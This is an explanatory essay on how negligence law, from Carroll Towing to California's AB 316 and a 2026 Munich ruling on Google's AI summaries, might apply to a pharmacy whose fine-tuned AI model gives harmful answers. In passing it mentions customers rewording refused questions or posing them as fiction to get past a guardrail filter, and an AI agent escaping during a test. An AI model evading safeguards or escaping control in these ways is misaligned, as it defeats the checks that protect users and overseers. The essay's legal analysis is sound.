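The best-known attempt to express reasonable care in numbers is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

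Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

For the pharmacy, suppose that fine-tuning and unfamiliar requests raise the number of harmful answers from 5 to 132 a month, which is 127 extra. Suppose also that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an injury that costs €2 million. The expected loss is then

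127 × 12 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × €2,000,000 ≈ €305,000 a year

If €60,000 a year would pay for better testing and the repairs that bring the number back to 5, the pharmacy fails Hand's test by not spending it.

The sum includes only the 127 extra answers because a precaution rarely removes the whole risk. P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk, as Weil (2023) explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Better testing would justify its cost here if it prevented more than 25 harmful answers a month.

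The result depends heavily on the chance of injury, the figure the pharmacy is least likely to know. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be about €30,000 and the testing would cost twice as much as it saved.

It also depends on which precaution the court considers. Suppose the injured customer's lawyer argues that the pharmacy should have set the filter's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.9. By the earlier estimate, that would block about 31,000 more harmless requests a month. Having a pharmacist answer each one, at three minutes per request and €40 an hour, would cost €744,000 a year, more than twice the expected loss. The lawyer would do better to argue for testing, or for sending only questions about doses to a pharmacist.

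### What courts do with such sums

Courts rarely have these figures and seldom decide a case by calculation. According to Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never used it to settle whether someone had been negligent. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a company took reasonable care. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, found that standard jury instructions typically refer to a "reasonable person" without defining one, while appeal judges tend to discuss costs and benefits.

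Cost and loss figures can still matter when one side has them. In a 1988 case that Jaeger describes, Zapata lost money through forged cheques and argued that its bank should have examined every signature. Doing so would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and prevented few if any losses, and the bank won. In a cigarette lighter case that Atiq recounts in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, the claimant argued that spending $50 million on childproofing would have prevented losses of $200–270 million. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find the manufacturer, Scripto, negligent, and the parties settled. McDonald's and Ford were less successful when they used the formula in their defence.

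Jaeger's experiments may help explain why such a defence fails. He gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. They judged defendants more harshly when the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss. But they also judged defendants more harshly when harm was more probable, even if the precaution wasn't worth its cost and they had been told so explicitly.

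The pharmacy's lawyer would therefore probably stress that each harmful answer has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone. The customer's lawyer could use the same figures to show that the extra answers give the pharmacy about a 1-in-7 chance of seriously injuring someone each year. However, people judging written examples haven't heard weeks of evidence as a jury would, and in most of continental Europe professional judges decide these cases.

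Even if the pharmacy fails Hand's test, the customer still has to prove causation, which usually means showing that better care would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If better testing would have prevented 127 of the 132 harmful answers, the chance that hers was among them is about 96%. If it would have prevented only 40, the testing would still have been worth its cost, but the chance would be about 30%, so the pharmacy could have been careless without being liable to her. Running her exact message through the repaired system would be better evidence than either percentage.

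### Industry practice and the limits of a filter

A company can defend itself by showing that it did what others in its industry do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, limits this defence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale. A working radio would have picked up a forecast of strong winds in time for the tugs to seek shelter. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. The others let their crews decide whether to bring their own, and the crews' sets on these two tugs were broken.

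Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so he held the tugs responsible. Judges still cite the case. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database page, lists a 2023 decision that cites it to explain why industry norms may fall short of reasonable care.

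Nobody seems to have counted how many downstream companies test their finished systems, so the pharmacy would need evidence of what similar businesses do. The customer could point to Uber, which tested several models before choosing its filter. A court might not expect a small pharmacy to match Uber's engineering, but writing a few hundred test questions is a small precaution, more like buying the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Custom still carries some weight. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether harbour custom should decide if a barge needed an attendant at night.

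The pharmacy can also argue, correctly, that no filter catches everything and that reasonable care doesn't mean perfect safety. The published studies support this argument because they found weaknesses in nearly every product they tested. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to other people.

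*The T.J. Hooper* contains a useful answer to this argument. Hand accepted that a sound barge may leak in a gale through weak spots that no inspection would find. He wrote that it therefore needs working pumps, but the pumps on these barges had failed after only perfunctory checks. A pharmacy that knows its filter will miss some questions likewise needs a backup, such as a pharmacist who takes over conversations about overdoses.

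### A customer's deliberate misuse

Courts sometimes hold that another person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and an injury, but usually not if the company should have been guarding against that act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left a customer's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper. A guardrail classifier is there to stop misuse, so the pharmacy can't always avoid liability by blaming the customer who misused the assistant.

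The kind of misuse matters because a reasonable pharmacy would expect some customers to reword a refused question or present it as fiction, but would have less reason to expect an attack computed from the classifier's weights. If a customer worked hard to overcome repeated refusals, a court may reduce her compensation, as it could under strict liability, or decide that she alone caused the harm.

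Suicide cases are particularly difficult because courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A pharmacy that lists self-harm among its assistant's risks and buys a filter against it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Whether it had a duty to prevent the death would depend on national or state law.

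### Trust in a specialist supplier

Older cases on bought components support both sides. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer and hadn't inspected it. New York's highest court held that a company selling finished cars had to put their parts through ordinary, simple tests. The judge, Benjamin Cardozo, contrasted this with an employer that had bought a tool for its workers and could properly rely on the manufacturer's skill because making tools wasn't its business.

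The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied similar reasoning in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959). A metal chip from a badly hardened tool had blinded a worker in one eye. His employer hadn't been negligent, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and couldn't have found the fault by reasonable inspection. Parliament changed the law for injured employees ten years later.

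*Davie* is a fairly good comparison for the developer's most specialised tests, such as those on pathogens. The pharmacy can reasonably trust those results unless it has a reason to doubt them. *MacPherson* is the better comparison for a guardrail classifier, because the pharmacy builds the filter into a product it sells under its own name and can check it with simple questions.

Neither case fits a fine-tuned model, because Buick and Davie's employer used the wheel and the tool without altering them. A company that fine-tunes a model is more like a buyer who reheats a hardened tool. The manufacturer's hardness test was accurate when the tool left the factory, but the buyer has no good reason to rely on it after the reheating.

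### California's AB 316

California's *AB 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The pharmacy fine-tuned its model and uses it every day, so in a Californian case the law would cover it as both a modifier and a user.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other companies. The pharmacy could still argue that the customer misread a correct answer, or that the vendor had secretly loosened the filter. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the statute doesn't create strict liability.

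The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), identifies no defendant who had used the banned argument successfully. It gives a Canadian example of a failed attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

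Two business groups opposed the Californian bill because they feared that courts would also exclude legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. In practice, it may be hard to separate the defence that the model decided by itself, which is no longer allowed, from the argument that nobody could have predicted its answer, which is about foreseeability. A lawyer can often present the same facts either way. Published failures make the foreseeability argument harder to believe.

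### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German ruling on false statements also bears on what a company must do after a warning. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing AI-written search summaries that connected a publisher and its subsidiary to subscription scams. The AI had confused them with other companies, and none of the web pages Google linked to made that connection.

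Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally free its author from liability. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google offered the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. A court might respond similarly to a pharmacy that tells customers to check every answer against the leaflet.

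The publisher had complained on 2 February, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. The judges considered whether Google had to check a summary only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide, because Google hadn't compared the text with its sources even after the publisher complained. The pharmacy could likewise compare an answer with the leaflets it was based on, and should do so as soon as a customer complains.

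The court granted an interim injunction, which under German law doesn't require fault, and awarded no damages, so this wasn't a negligence ruling. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to the law firm Grunecker in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That reasoning would help the pharmacy less than it helps a search engine, because the pharmacy chose the leaflets itself.

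Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomes the Munich result and argues that the law should hold a company responsible for an AI agent as it would for an employee. Under that rule, a court hearing a negligence claim would still have to decide how much care the company owed.

### The dispute in the European Parliament

The EU has no common rules on fault-based claims over AI, so national negligence law applies, and the customer's burden of proof depends on where she sues. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and, in some cases, to prove causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

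Members of the European Parliament argued about this on 22 October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover AI testing and development too, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

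The AI Act is only a partial answer because it mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. The product liability directive does, but it wouldn't cover harm from an AI agent that escapes during a test, before any product is on sale. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The pharmacy should plan for the existing national rules, since a new proposal would take years to become law.

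### Records that show care and prove knowledge

Now that the autonomy defence is gone in California, Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring, human oversight and model updates. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy also advises documenting risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. But these records can also support the injured customer's claim.

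| Record | How it can show care | What else it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's written answers | The pharmacy asked about weaknesses before it bought the filter | It knew that the filter did badly on new prompts |
| Test results and tolerable rates | It measured the danger and set limits beforehand | It knew roughly how many harmful answers to expect |
| Logs and reviewers' notes | Someone was checking the assistant's answers | The date on which an employee first saw the fault |
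| The decision to launch | The managers considered alternatives | They rejected a safer one because of its cost |

Avoiding tests to keep bad results off the record is a poor strategy, because the customer can still argue that a reasonable company would have tested, and the pharmacy would have no results to show in reply. Deleting results once a lawsuit is likely is worse, because courts can punish the deletion or assume that the deleted results were damaging.

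The pharmacy's response to a bad result matters more than the result itself. Suppose an email reads, "The filter misses two thirds of the new overdose questions, but we launch on Monday." It proves that the pharmacy knew of the danger and gives no sign that anyone dealt with it. If the email added that a pharmacist would answer all dose questions until the filter passed a new test, it would be evidence of care.

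A company shouldn't delay a repair for fear of creating evidence against itself. In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after the accident to prove negligence, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company denies it.

The pharmacy should write down its reasons when it makes each decision, because an explanation invented later can do more harm than none. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's attendant made up a story to explain his absence, and the court treated the story as evidence that he had no excuse.
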